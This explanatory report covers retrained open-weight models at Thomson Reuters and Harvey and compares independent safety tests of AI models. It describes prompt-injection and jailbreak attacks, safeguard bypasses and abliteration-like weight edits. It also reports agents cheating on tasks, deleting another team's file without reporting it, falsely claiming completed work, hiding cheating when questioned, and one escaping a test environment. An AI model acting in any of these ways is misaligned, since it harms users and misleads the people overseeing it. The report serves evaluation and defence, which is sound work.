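Most of the fine-tuning experiments used small models that no firm was selling. In August 2026, two legal-software companies published results for much larger models that they had retrained for their own products. Thomson Reuters started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Harvey from Moonshot's Kimi K3, both Chinese open-weight models. Thomson Reuters published safety scores for the original model and both models derived from it. Harvey published scores for legal work and cost.

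### From Qwen to Snowdon to Thomson

Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters. Its technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company turned Qwen into a model for lawyers, tax advisers and journalists. A laboratory the company runs with Imperial College London first changed how Qwen handles contested political and historical subjects, and named the result Snowdon-1.0-Large. Thomson Reuters then trained Snowdon on professional material to make Thomson-1.0-Large.

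The laboratory began by editing Qwen's weights directly. It recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered two sets of questions, one that brought out the unwanted political behaviour and one that didn't. The average difference between the two sets gave a direction, v, scaled to length 1. For a weight matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W + b(vᵀW), where vᵀb = −λ

This removes a share λ of the matrix's output along v. If the output is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the simplest version of the edit leaves (0, 4). The laboratory's version also adjusts other parts of the output to minimise changes to the model's general behaviour. The method refines abliteration, the technique CAISI warned can remove a model's refusals.

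The model then went through preference training, where it learned to favour the better of two answers, meaning the one that followed a published set of principles called the Public AI Constitution. Experts wrote or corrected some of these better answers, and three open models rewrote others. An automatic judge threw out rewrites that refused to answer or dodged the question.

To turn Snowdon into Thomson, the company trained it on 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third from synthetic text based on them, and a third from general material meant to preserve what the model had already learned. The company then did more preference training and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

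The computing for Thomson's final training run cost under $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and outside suppliers, but most of that paid for reusable research and infrastructure. A firm that already has these can retrain the next open-weight model fairly cheaply. In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) says the company has already changed the base model many times and will keep doing so.

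Thomson's first use is in Tabular Analysis, a bulk document review tool in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's assistant for lawyers. LawNext reports that the company chose this tool because document review has a clear, measurable standard of accuracy. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that cost was one of the main reasons for building the model and that CoCounsel still relies mostly on Claude. Thomson may therefore have replaced Claude in Tabular Analysis, but Thomson Reuters doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

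### Safety scores at each stage

Chen and colleagues report three measures under safety and values, all out of 100.

Political neutrality means treating contested political subjects even-handedly. The laboratory used a related test on Snowdon, in which five judge models grade each answer to a geopolitical question and vote on which way it leans.

Robustness here combines only two legal tests. In one, a user asks the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain why the case can't be used. In the other, the model must identify when a legal question lacks necessary facts, such as which state's law applies.

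Adversarial testing measures the share of 11,167 hostile or risky prompts that a model handles acceptably. Of these, 3,867 are basic prompts and 7,300 are variants that disguise some of the basic prompts or add jailbreaks.

| Model | Political neutrality | Robustness | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.5 | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 85.3 | 42.2 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 97.3 | 60.3 | 93.4 |
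| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.8 | 78.2 | not run |

Realignment raised neutrality by 34 points but cut robustness by 24.5 and the adversarial score by 17. Later training recovered about three-quarters of the robustness loss and 85% of the adversarial loss. It combined new documents, preference training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the scores which of these helped. Kardos-Nyheim says a team of lawyers worked on bias, neutrality and toxic behaviour as training objectives, which may explain part of the recovery.

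The average across all the report's benchmarks rose slightly from Qwen to Snowdon, from 73.0 to 73.6, because it includes neutrality and leaves out adversarial testing. A buyer who looked only at that average would have missed the worse adversarial results. Chen and colleagues describe the output of each stage as a complete model that an institution could use directly. An institution with little money might well stop after the realignment, which took roughly a nine-hundredth of the computing that went into Thomson. Its model would be more neutral than the original Qwen but would fail about 2,360 of the adversarial prompts, compared with Qwen's 450 or so.

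The method doesn't seem to make the damage inevitable. The laboratory also realigned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose neutrality rose from 78.5 to 91.5 while its robustness fell by only 1.4 points and its adversarial score by 1.5. After the later training, the small Thomson model beat its base on neutrality and robustness and matched it on the adversarial score. The smaller Qwen was more neutral to begin with, so it may have needed a gentler edit.

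### Where the losses fell

The robustness score combines two tests with very different results. Chen and colleagues report separate scores for spotting missing facts, which barely changed, at 52.7 for Qwen, 51.1 for Snowdon and 57.9 for Thomson. If robustness is a plain average of the two tests, as several of the report's other category scores are, the scores for handling overruled cases would be about 81, 33 and 63 for the same three models, and about 99 for Claude Opus 4.8.

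On that reading, Thomson mishandles more than a third of requests to argue from a precedent that is no longer good law, while Claude mishandles almost none. That would be a serious weakness in a tool that drafts court documents. It matters much less in Tabular Analysis, which extracts information from documents, but the company plans to use Thomson across its legal and tax products.

The adversarial prompts fall into seven categories. The table gives the percentage that each model handled acceptably.

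| Category (number of prompts) | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable information (2,700) | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
| Professional limits and oversight (1,200) | 99.8 | 93.2 | 98.9 |
| Jailbreaks and attacks on instructions (1,077) | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Privacy and confidentiality (1,100) | 99.0 | 92.4 | 99.0 |
| Political viewpoints (450) | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Harmful content and misuse (4,190) | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
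| Refusing only when warranted (450) | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

Snowdon lost most on reliable information, which covers faults such as inventing facts. It also did much worse on political viewpoints, even though its neutrality score had risen sharply. The two tests probably reward different things. The laboratory had trained Snowdon to answer political questions instead of dodging them, which gave it more chances to state an opinion.

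Thomson's pass rate on harmful content was 91.2%, compared with 93.4% for Qwen. That amounts to about 370 failures instead of 276, or a third more. A firm that cares about misuse should probably compare failures, since high pass rates can look almost the same.

While making Snowdon, the laboratory measured how often the model refused unsafe requests, and it reports a fall of only 0.8 percentage points. If that figure covers the large model, the check missed most of the damage. In a larger adversarial test, also run with reasoning switched off, the large model's overall score fell by 14.7 points and its score on harmful content by 14.4. That test disguises many of its requests, which may explain the bigger drop.

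GLM-5.2 graded every answer in the adversarial tests, wrote about two-thirds of the basic prompts, and was one of the models tested. Chen and colleagues didn't compare its grades with human judgements, and they warn against treating the results as a general safety certification. In the Korean fine-tuning experiment, human readers confirmed only part of the rise in unsafe answers that an automatic judge had found, so Snowdon's true loss could be smaller than 17 points. However, GLM-5.2 graded all three models on the same prompts, and only a very unusual bias could by itself produce a fall and recovery this large.

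### The missing score for Claude

Thomson beat Claude Opus 4.8 on neutrality but clearly lost to it on robustness. Chen and colleagues didn't run the adversarial test on Claude or any other closed model because, they explain, closed services probably have hidden guardrails that would make the comparison unfair.

That is a good reason if the aim is to compare the weights alone. But a law firm choosing between Claude and Thomson wants to compare the services it would use, and Claude's guardrails are part of the service it would pay for. The fair comparison for the firm is Claude with its guardrails against Thomson with whatever protections Thomson Reuters runs around it.

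The report is also less strict about its scores for legal work. Chen and colleagues accept that closed suppliers may add hidden instructions or route requests between models, but they call this unavoidable and publish the closed models' scores anyway. They could have published the adversarial scores with the same warning.

The company produced the safety results itself, as it did the rest. LawNext made the same point about the first benchmarks, released in July, and found that the test conditions were uneven. Thomson used extra computing on some tasks, while GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode. The company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, replied that the extra computing had raised Thomson's average only from 0.787 to 0.789.

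### What Harvey's benchmark rewards

Harvey sells law firms AI tools that have long run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* says OpenAI also invests in Harvey. Harvey's new model, Tenet, is a version of Kimi K3 that it retrained with the inference provider Fireworks AI. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* calls the results initial, and the company says it still has to move the work from research to production.

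Harvey measures Tenet mainly on its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. An agent gets a short request, written as if from a law firm partner, and a folder of documents about a client. It has to find the relevant material and produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. A judge model checks the work against a list of specific requirements. Harvey's training tasks, which have the same structure, average 50 requirements each.

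The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement. Harvey's partner Fireworks AI justifies this strictness by noting that a single missed point can undermine a legal document. The strictness also means that small improvements can produce large changes in the score. If every task had 50 requirements and an agent met each one independently with probability q, its all-pass rate would be q⁵⁰, which is 10.8% for q = 0.9565 and 19.7% for q = 0.968. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent could nearly double its score by meeting slightly more of them.

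Those two rates are the ones Harvey reports for Kimi K3 and Tenet.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

Tenet costs slightly more per task than Kimi K3, but it gets more tasks fully right. Dividing the cost per task by the all-pass rate gives about $30 per fully correct task for Tenet, compared with $52 for Kimi K3.

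Some of the gains are less certain. LAB Contracts has only 50 held-out tasks, so a difference of one task is two percentage points. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but used the published score for Kimi K3, which came from a different harness. Harvey discloses that Kimi K3 scores 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so retraining accounts for only about 6.5 of the 15 points. That smaller gain is still encouraging, because Harvey hadn't trained Tenet on this benchmark.

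LAB scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI cites 26.7% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which used a different harness, while Harvey cites 10.8% from another testing firm, Vals. Chen and colleagues report much higher scores on the same benchmark, 83.7 for Kimi K3 and 85.7 for Thomson, presumably because they award partial credit. Thomson's 85.7 therefore can't be compared with Tenet's 19.7%.

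### How Harvey trained Tenet and what it checked

Harvey trained Tenet by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 invented legal tasks, using roughly 150 GPUs for two months. The model attempted each task eight times, and an older Kimi model graded the attempts. The reward depended on the share of requirements met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work and a small preference for brevity. Training made the model more likely to repeat the choices in attempts that scored above the average for the task, such as a 0.85 when the eight attempts averaged 0.70. Harvey also rewarded the model for using fewer tokens when the work was equally good, which helped limit the cost.

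The published description of the reward covers refusals and resistance to attack only where a task's own requirements do. The fine-tuning experiments showed that training on harmless work can weaken refusals. But most of those experiments trained models to imitate written answers, and Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused little or no forgetting of other abilities. Tenet may therefore have kept most of Kimi K3's safety behaviour, but only a test would show whether it did.

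Harvey did check whether retraining had weakened Tenet's legal knowledge. It tested the model on LegalBench, two sets of questions about contracts and merger agreements, and two tests of professional reasoning, and reports that performance didn't decline. On the hard part of one reasoning test, the score went from 36.0% to 36.8%, which isn't a statistically significant change. These checks are useful to a law firm because a model could write better memos after retraining but know less about contract law.

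Neither Harvey's post nor Fireworks AI's includes any safety results, such as a refusal rate, an attack success rate or a test of whether Tenet reports its own work honestly. Both companies may have run such tests privately, and Fireworks AI has promised a fuller technical account of the training. For now, a law firm can learn from the two posts how much Tenet costs per task, but not whether it is easier to misuse or hijack than Kimi K3.

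The safety evidence about Kimi K3 covers the model before Harvey retrained it, so it doesn't settle how safe the retrained model is. Chen and colleagues gave the original 33.5 for neutrality, 72.7 for robustness and 87.3 on the adversarial prompts, and government testers examined its hacking ability in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The much shorter training that turned Qwen into Snowdon changed the adversarial score by 17 points.

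Harvey has retrained other open-weight models for narrower jobs. It used GLM-5.2 for a tool that extracts answers from up to 10,000 documents. Harvey reports that the tool gives slightly better answers and much better citations than the strongest rival models, at about a tenth of the cost. It also trained a small Qwen model to search a law firm's past work. Harvey gives no safety results for these models either, so a customer could rely on three retrained models with no published information about how retraining affected their safety.

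### The same kind of harness with and without safety tests

Both companies had the means to measure safety, since each could run a fixed set of tests on its base model, its retrained model and several rivals, then compare the scores. Thomson Reuters' adversarial test is another set of prompts with a scoring rule, and the company has already run it on Kimi K3. Running a similar set on Tenet would take little work compared with two months of training.

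The companies' different interests probably explain much of the contrast. Thomson Reuters publishes news, so a model that repeated a government's line on a disputed border could embarrass it badly. It also released the weights of the small Thomson model, which outsiders can now test. Harvey's customers are law firms, and its post is for people who want to know whether Tenet does good legal work at a reasonable price. That would fit the pattern at Lindy and Uber, whose published measures also followed what the business cared about most.

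Thomson Reuters' adversarial test set contains only text prompts, so it doesn't show how an agent with tools responds to an instruction hidden in a document. Lawyers' agents are unusually exposed to such instructions because much of what they read comes from the other side. In a lawsuit, an opponent could hand over 40,000 pages, one of which has a line of white text telling any AI reviewer to leave that page out of its summary.

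## Independent safety tests of the models firms switch to

Governments, charities and security companies test open-weight models too, usually in the form the developer released. Their results cover several models that firms run unchanged, as well as Kimi K3, the base model for Harvey's Tenet, but not retrained versions such as Tenet itself.

### CAISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 covers hijacking and misuse but has no test of honesty. For hijacking, CAISI ran the model as an office assistant with simulated email, calendar and documents. It planted attacks in all three and gave the attacker four goals, for 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI used a practice set of scenarios to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on a fresh set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

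CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. The system needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than against the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so the ranking could change in other situations.

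The results on misuse depended on how CAISI asked. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the model's answers less detailed. CAISI also gave the model ten tasks with no openly malicious purpose that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and it refused none of them. Security staff also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them, but a criminal can get the same help by leaving out the reason for asking.

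GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct.

Unlike the open-weight models, the American models had system-level safeguards switched on in these tests, so the gap may not be due to the weights alone. A firm that adds a good filter to GLM-5.2, or buys from a host that runs one, might get considerably better results than CAISI did.

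GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than the Chinese models CAISI tested a year earlier. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, DeepSeek's models in 2025 were easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away users' login details. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking measured capability and censorship but gave no results for hijacking or refusals.

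### How models hold up against repeated hijacking attempts

Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Attackers hijacked every model at least once. The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from CAISI and UK AISI but also from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it isn't wholly independent of the developers.

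CAISI notes that some models were hijacked far more often than others, and that more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the reverse. If a firm switches to a less resistant model, attackers can therefore reuse attacks they have already developed for the most resistant ones.

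Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures the chance that at least one of 15 different hijacking attacks succeeds. The figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article. The last column is a rough conversion to the chance that a single attack succeeds.

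| Model | Weights | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Implied chance per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% | 17.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% | 0.16% |

The conversion assumes that the attacks are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. The chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, or 64.7% when p is 6.7%. Real attacks vary in strength, and an attacker who knows which ones work on Kimi will use those first.

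The Claude models came close behind the two Gemini models. InternetUA reports that open models did considerably worse than closed ones on this benchmark. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could tempt it to flatter its customers. It is also developing 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron came last, so there is no sign that it favoured Nvidia.

An earlier benchmark, LivePI, had more mixed results. *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on the benchmark-score site Wizwand, lists these attack success rates from May 2026: 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model which Cursor's Composer 2 is built on, was harder to hijack than two of the three closed models.

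The part of LivePI closest to the furniture retailer's problem is its test of email attacks. The rates in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* work out to ten successes in 50 attempts against GPT-5.3-Codex, six against Gemini 3.1 Pro, three each against Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and one against Claude Opus 4.6. With so few attempts, even the gap between ten and three could be due to chance.

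Google's Gemini had the worst overall rate of the five models in May, and a newer Gemini had the best rate on Gray Swan's test in December. The tests differ, so we can't measure the improvement, but a developer's record with its last model can be a poor guide to its next one.

The rates also vary greatly with the design of the test. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026) ran eight leading models as office agents through 147 hijacking scenarios, and every frontier model failed most of them. The authors' employer, Alice, works on AI safety commercially and so has an interest in alarming results, but the scenarios may also just be harder than those in other tests. A 2% rate on one test can't be compared with a 60% rate on another, so a buyer comparing two models needs results from the same test.

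Developers' own figures have the same problem. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four American developers and found that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 uses an outside benchmark, an attack tool and an internal test with 129 browser environments, whereas OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 uses an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Because the tests differ, the two models can't be ranked from those documents.

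### Refusals that give way under pressure

The most recent evidence on misuse comes from July 2026, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to hack the network or build exploits.

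The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The two institutes also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, because they wanted to measure ability. So the scores don't show that Claude would carry out such an attack for an ordinary customer.

In October, Moonshot tried to deal with the hacking problem in Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). For an open-weight model, this could work better than refusal training, because someone who downloads the weights can strip out the refusals but would have to teach the model any skill it really lacks.

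Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the model's safeguards in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. When they asked it directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it complied with 0.3% of requests. After they bypassed its safeguards, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. Their method needs more control over the model than a person typing into a company's chat window normally has, so the risk is greater for a firm that resells access to the model than for one that builds a shopping assistant on it.

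FAR.AI got similar results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without changes. Lindy runs a different version, V4 Flash, so these rates don't apply directly to its assistant.

Some closed models are also easy to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models.

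| Closed model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

These amounts depend on FAR.AI's own toolkit and assume a low-effort attacker, so an expert could probably break the protections for less. The amounts still differ greatly between models. A firm that kept to closed models for safety could have chosen Grok 4.5, whose protections an attacker could break for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two.

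Gray Swan found smaller differences among newer closed models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. An attacker can try many times, and Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

A firm's choice of model probably has little effect on most of this harm. A would-be poisoner can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not the furniture retailer uses it to answer customers. The retailer adds to the danger only if its chatbot makes the same help easier to get or more anonymous. Its stronger reason to care about refusals is its own reputation, which would suffer lasting damage if someone shared a screenshot of its chatbot explaining how to make nerve gas.

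### Cheating, open and closed

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* uses an outside evaluation of GLM-5.2 to argue that open-weight models in general are far behind on safety. Gray Swan's hijacking results fit that view, but its cheating results fit it much less well.

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark gives agents ordinary work and counts how often they take a shortcut that satisfies the scorer without properly doing the job. These shortcuts include tampering with the scorer and crossing a limit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

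| Model | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The models that did best were all closed, but so were the two that did worst. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the Claude models could be due to chance, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly too large for that.

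Developer and version seem to matter more than the licence. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a cheating rate of 8.0%, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Businesses in Ramp's index have mostly saved money by moving to cheaper closed models, and Flash is Google's line of fast, cheap models. A firm that moved an agent from Neon to Flash would keep the same supplier and contract, but its agent might cheat nearly eight times as often. All four open-weight models had lower cheating rates than Flash.

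Cheating can also help a model pass a task eval. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and had each run audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. A firm that checks only final results could therefore pick a model that cheats over one that scores slightly lower without cheating.

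Firms can reduce cheating without changing models. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. A firm that uses such instructions has to test them on its own model.

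Leading closed models have also cheated in government tests. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it helps the model reach its goal and is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model UK AISI tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit it. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor UK AISI uses to read each model's reasoning and actions may miss some cases.

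OpenAI's own test, which used hard or impossible tasks, had caught GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its limits in 48% of runs, four times the rate given above for the same model. The results vary so much between tests that none of these percentages predicts how often an agent would cheat at office work, where most tasks are possible and few involve hacking.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped from a British government testing environment, according to the American company Frontier Security. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had seen similar breaches, so it would be unfair to blame Chinese or open-weight models in particular. Firms should probably build stronger barriers, on the assumption that any capable agent may try to get past a weak one.

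### Matching test results to a business use

A model's overall safety ranking is of limited use to a buyer because each job exposes the firm to different failures.

| Use | Results that matter most | Results that matter least |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document sorter that can only choose a label | Accuracy, including on documents that contain attacks | Biology and hacking refusals |
| Email agent that can look up orders and send replies | Hijacking over many attempts | Biology refusals |
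| Public shopping chatbot with no access to customer data | Jailbreaks and over-refusal | Cheating on long tasks |
| Coding agent that works unattended | Cheating, and hijacking through outside code | Biology refusals |

GLM-5.2 will discuss dangerous biology, but that is no reason to keep it out of the retailer's email sorter, where the worst it can do is misfile an email. The retailer could reasonably use Kimi K3.1 Pro there too, if it was accurate and cheap enough.

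The email agent is different. Suppose that ten of every 10,000 emails contain an attack and that each successful attack costs the retailer $1,000. At the rough success rates implied by Gray Swan's results, the retailer would lose about $670 per 10,000 emails with Kimi K3.1 Pro and about $16 with Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi would therefore have to save at least 6.5 cents per email to be the better choice. In the earlier invented comparison of three agents, moving from model A to model B saved 7 cents per task, so losses from the additional successful attacks would cancel almost all of that saving. At that saving, Kimi would clearly be the better choice if attacks were ten times rarer. To choose between the models, the retailer needs a rough idea of how often people attack it, which few firms have.

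No model in Gray Swan's published results is best for every use. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hijacking rate, but the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0–19.5% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, so it would be the more natural choice for a coding agent that runs overnight unsupervised.

Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that independent results matter particularly to firms that host an open model for their own staff or customers, because they need to know what protection comes with the model by default. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its figures are more relevant to these firms than to customers of an inference provider.

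Outside tests also take time. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the model's release, and FAR.AI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro came 16 days after Moonshot announced it. That is fast for careful work, but an engineer with a harness can get task scores for a new model the day it comes out. Waiting three weeks would cost the retailer about $230 in lost savings on an email sorter, at the prices in the earlier example.

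## What safety tests in a company's own harness can detect

The retailer can run its own safety tests before it switches models, without waiting for outside testers. Its harness can send a model an attack as easily as a customer's question. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends such attacks as a complement to evals because ordinary quality tests may miss the failures that attacks expose. Once the retailer has written a set of safety cases, it can run them on every model it considers.

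Firms that sell help with switching don't always include safety test cases. *Migration kit*, from the inference provider Doubleword, helps firms move from GPT and Claude to open-weight models. Its worked example runs 150 support tickets through each candidate and scores accuracy, output format, cost and speed, but not safety. The run cost $1.20 on Claude Fable 5, 33 cents on Kimi K3 and half a cent on Qwen3.6-35B. At those prices, 3,000 safety cases would cost $24 on Claude Fable 5. Testing an agent that takes many steps might cost a few hundred dollars, but even that is too little to justify leaving safety out.

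### A minimal set for an email agent

Suppose the retailer wants to replace the model behind an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $50. The retailer needs at least four groups of test cases.

In one group of tests, the retailer adds hidden instructions to real old emails, telling the agent to forward other customers' messages, change a delivery address or refund a stranger. It should put the instructions in different places, such as the body, a quoted reply and an attachment, and report the results separately for each of the attacker's goals. In one set of CAISI tests, the average attack success rate of 57% gave equal weight to sending a stranger a harmless email and stealing a user's files, although the theft would do far more damage.

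Other tests use no hidden text and check whether the agent stays within its authority, for example when a customer demands a $400 refund or asks for a neighbour's order history. Baek, Noh and colleagues ran a similar test on three unnamed models in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. A pushy customer with a late laptop asked for supplier details that the agent wasn't allowed to give. In Singapore's ten runs per model, one closed model and one open-weight model met every correctness criterion but had a safety failure in every run. The other closed model never disclosed the details but scored 3.3 points lower on correctness, so a firm that measured only correctness would have ranked the safest model last.

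The retailer tests for false reports of completed work by giving the agent jobs it can't finish. The refund tool returns an error, or an attachment won't open. The harness then compares the agent's reply with the log of its actions. Baek and colleagues saw an agent tell a new employee that it had attached the staff handbook when it had attached nothing. Another agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, then added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar.

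The remaining group contains harmless requests that might sound alarming, such as an email from a customer who wants to kill the woodworm in a table or asks which address the retailer has for her. Without these cases, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

To score an agent's safety, Baek and colleagues use yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), because a question about "sensitive information" leaves too much to the grader's judgment. They check the messages the agent sent, since its own report can be wrong. One agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on her account and then reported that it hadn't. They also mark a question as not applicable if the agent never got far enough to fail it. This applied to as many as 19.1% of the safety questions for one model, and a firm that counted them as passes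 would reward agents for getting less done.

### Open tools

Open-source tools already cover much of this set. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* lists tests for hidden instructions, data theft, access to other users' records, agents that take too much initiative, and over-refusal. Effloow Lab, a developer blog, counted 155 kinds of attack in Promptfoo in May 2026. According to the blog, OpenAI has bought Promptfoo but kept it open-source.

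UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* is a free library of tests for Inspect, the institute's own harness. It includes a benchmark of attacks on agents and a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie. The institute's wider catalogue, *Evals*, lists HiL-Bench, whose 600 tasks test whether a coding agent asks for help when unsure. CAISI has also released an improved version of AgentDojo that works with Inspect.

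The retailer still has to write the cases about its own refund rules, and probably most of the cases about false reports. This is because Promptfoo has a general test for invented facts, but none specifically for an agent that claims to have sent an email it never sent.

### How many cases a firm needs

Ten runs were enough to identify the two models that failed every time in the laptop scenario, but they are much weaker evidence about the model that never failed. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n. Ten runs without a failure give a limit of 26%. With 150 cases and no failures, the limit is 2%, so one attack in 50 could still succeed.

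Comparing two models usually takes more cases. The number needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

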